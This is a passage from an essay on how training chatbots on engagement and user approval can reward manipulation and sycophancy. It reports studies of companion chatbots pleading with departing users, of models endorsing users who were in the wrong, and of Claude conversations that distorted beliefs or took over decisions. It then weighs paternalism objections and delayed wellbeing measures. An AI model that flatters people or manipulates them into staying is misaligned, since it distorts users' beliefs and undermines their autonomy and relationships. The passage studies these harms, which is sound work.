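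With K = 1, Chai's rule would label a chatbot's plea for the user to stay as good even if the user replied "I'm leaving now", because that reply counts as a further message. The label would clearly not reflect what the user wanted.

Tracking retention would reveal only some of these tactics. People said they would be much more likely to quit an app whose character grabbed their arm or claimed to exist only for them. The "one more thing" reply kept people longest and had no significant effect on their intention to quit, although readers found it more manipulative than a neutral farewell. A developer who tracked both session length and retention would probably not notice a problem with it.

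The participants were paid, had not used the chatbot before, and got only one such reply. Someone who gets a "one more thing" reply every night for a month may stop answering or start to resent it.

### Approval of flattering advice

Approval is a more direct signal than time spent chatting, since the user is at least judging the reply. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested what people approve of when they ask for advice about a quarrel. They first found that flattery is common, with eleven models endorsing people's actions 49% more often than human advisers did. When the models judged Reddit posts whose readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, they sided with the writer 51% of the time.

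The researchers then ran three randomised experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of the Reddit disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns.

| After endorsement rather than criticism | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
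|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +43% to +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −21% to −28% | −10% |

Participants rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. After discussing real conflicts, they were also 13% more inclined to use the endorsing chatbot again. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read endorsement.

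These experiments show cause and effect, but they compare two extremes. In the live chats, according to a 2025 preprint of the study, one version of GPT-4o had to treat the user's actions as justified and the other had to treat them as unjustified, whatever the user had done. Some participants must have behaved reasonably in their conflicts, so they had good reason to give the critical chatbot a low rating. Apologising less is also not always a mistake. The imagined disputes avoid this problem because Reddit users had already judged the writer to be in the wrong, but participants had no relationship of their own at stake in them.

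There was also no neutral version, partly because people tended to take neutral replies as agreement. The figures therefore combine any harm from flattery with any benefit from criticism. Even so, a reward model trained on these ratings would favour replies that endorsed the user in the very cases where outsiders thought the user was wrong.

### Approval and regret in Claude conversations

People who use a chatbot on their own account may rate it differently from paid participants. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by researchers at Anthropic, used automated tools to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for conversations that could disempower the user in one of three ways:

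- by distorting their beliefs, for example by confirming a fantasy of persecution
- by making moral judgements for them, such as declaring a partner toxic
- by taking over personal decisions, such as scripting every message to someone they were dating.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Rates were higher when people discussed relationships or lifestyle.

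In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline, for all three kinds of disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. It sometimes gave a higher score to the more disempowering reply.

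The link between riskier conversations and thumbs-up ratings is only a correlation. Claude's riskier conversations are often personal, and users may rate personal ones more generously whatever Claude says, as Meta's users seem to do with hearts. In most cases, the researchers measured only the potential for harm, since they could not see what users did afterwards.

A few conversations showed signs that users had acted on Claude's judgements or sent messages it wrote. Approval in these conversations was below average, according to The Decoder, a technology news site, and some users wrote that they should have listened to their own intuition. This is the most direct evidence that a thumbs-up can differ from a user's later opinion. But users who were happy with the result had less reason to come back and discuss it, so the logs probably overrepresent users who regretted it.

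The only users whose approval did not fall in this way were those who had adopted false beliefs. People can see that a message has upset a friend, but someone who believes in a conspiracy may never find out that it isn't real.

### Users who notice flattery and users who want it

Many people notice flattery and dislike it. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users complained that every answer opened with praise for the question. Others tested ChatGPT for flattery. One proposed business ideas they knew to be bad and found that ChatGPT supported them all. Others pretended to be someone else, or gave the same prompt to Claude or Gemini and compared the answers. Some also saw the offers of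 further help at the end of replies as attempts to keep them talking.

The researchers estimated from a rough count of emotional words that about 9% of the discussion expressed serious concern about sycophancy. This figure is weak evidence about users in general, because the researchers had searched for posts using words related to flattery.

These users show that training on approval can sometimes discourage flattery. Someone who notices a chatbot praising a bad idea may give it a thumbs-down, and a reward model can learn from that. But many people don't notice. Cheng and colleagues found that participants called the endorsing chatbot fair or objective about as often as they did the critical one. Training on approval should therefore discourage obvious flattery more than subtle flattery, and could teach a chatbot to flatter people in ways they don't recognise.

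Noshin and colleagues also found people who wanted affirmation and knew ChatGPT was being sycophantic. Many were dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation, and used ChatGPT for reassurance they could not get elsewhere. The researchers conclude that removing sycophancy altogether may be a mistake.

### The charge of paternalism

Revealed preference is the idea that people's choices are the best evidence of what they want. Someone who takes this view could say that the studies above replace users' values with those of researchers. A scale of problematic use, for example, depends on a judgment about how much use is too much. A widower who talks to a chatbot every evening may have considered his alternatives more carefully than anyone who reads his log. Sharma and colleagues accept part of this argument, saying that deferring to a chatbot isn't disempowering in itself and that the high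 ratings might reflect a lasting wish to defer.

The objection is strong against a chatbot that lectures its users or cuts off their conversations, but much weaker against a developer who stops rewarding length or approval, because users can still talk as long as they like and ask for as much warmth as they want. Training a chatbot to prolong conversations also changes the options people choose between, so it isn't a neutral way of respecting their choices.

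People's choices can also conflict. A user might say goodbye to a chatbot, then reply when it pleads with them to stay. A developer who counts only the reply has decided that the user's wish to leave doesn't matter. Regret is also the user's own judgement, so taking it into account does not impose anyone else's values.

*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper that calls for chatbots designed around long-term wellbeing, suggests that companies offer an optional mode in which users choose the chatbot's role: a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks things through, or a coach that challenges them. The chatbot would have to explain any disagreement, and the user could overrule it.

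The role a user chooses for a chatbot, such as coach, probably reflects their considered wishes better than a thumbs-up they give during a family argument. But offering the choice would not protect people who believe a flattering chatbot is objective, because they have no reason to switch to a coach. The company would also still have to decide what to reward in the ordinary mode.

### Slower measures

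Anderson and colleagues would also change the reward to include outcomes that appear days or weeks later, such as less regret or steady progress towards a goal. The table compares four such measures.

| Measure | What it captures | Main difficulty | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed survey | The user's opinion once the consequences are clearer | Few people answer, and those who do may be unusual | Meta trained a video ranker on surveys, but asked right after viewing |
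| Task success | Whether the code worked or the booking went through | Many conversations have no task that anyone can check | Cursor trains its coding model on how users respond to its edits |
| Regret | Advice the user wishes they had not taken | It appears late, and only if users return or someone asks | Anderson and colleagues propose it as a reward |
| Wellbeing scale | Changes in loneliness, dependence or mood | Other events in people's lives have large effects | OpenAI and MIT used scales to compare versions, not as a reward |

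As an example of the costs, the OpenAI and MIT trial recruited 2,539 people and paid $100 to each of the 39% who finished, or about $98,000 in all. The participants and ChatGPT exchanged more than 300,000 messages, or roughly 300 for each person who finished. If someone's loneliness score rose by half a point over the month, the score wouldn't show which of those messages, if any, was responsible. Anderson and colleagues call this the credit-assignment problem.

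Wellbeing scales are therefore better suited to comparing finished chatbots than to scoring replies. A trial needs about 1,570 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, which is very few for a company with hundreds of millions of users. It is harder to get participants' consent and to wait a month, since ordinary A/B tests can take only a week.

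A developer could get a faster signal by training a reward model to predict how users will answer a delayed survey, as social media platforms do with their own surveys. Such a model would have far fewer labels than one trained on session length, so its reward model error would be larger, but its signal error would probably be smaller. The tradeoff could be worthwhile, since collecting more survey answers would reduce the reward model error.

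Delayed opinions, like immediate ones, can rest on a mistaken belief that the chatbot encouraged. If a chatbot persuades someone that they were right in a quarrel, they have no reason to regret refusing to apologise, and will report a month later that the advice was good. For such cases, a developer needs to check the reply itself, or give users the facts they lacked and then ask again. Cheng and colleagues came close to the second approach when they told each participant, at the end of the live chats, whether the chatbot had been set up to agree or disagree with them. A second rating at that point would measure how much approval remains once people know why the chatbot took their side.
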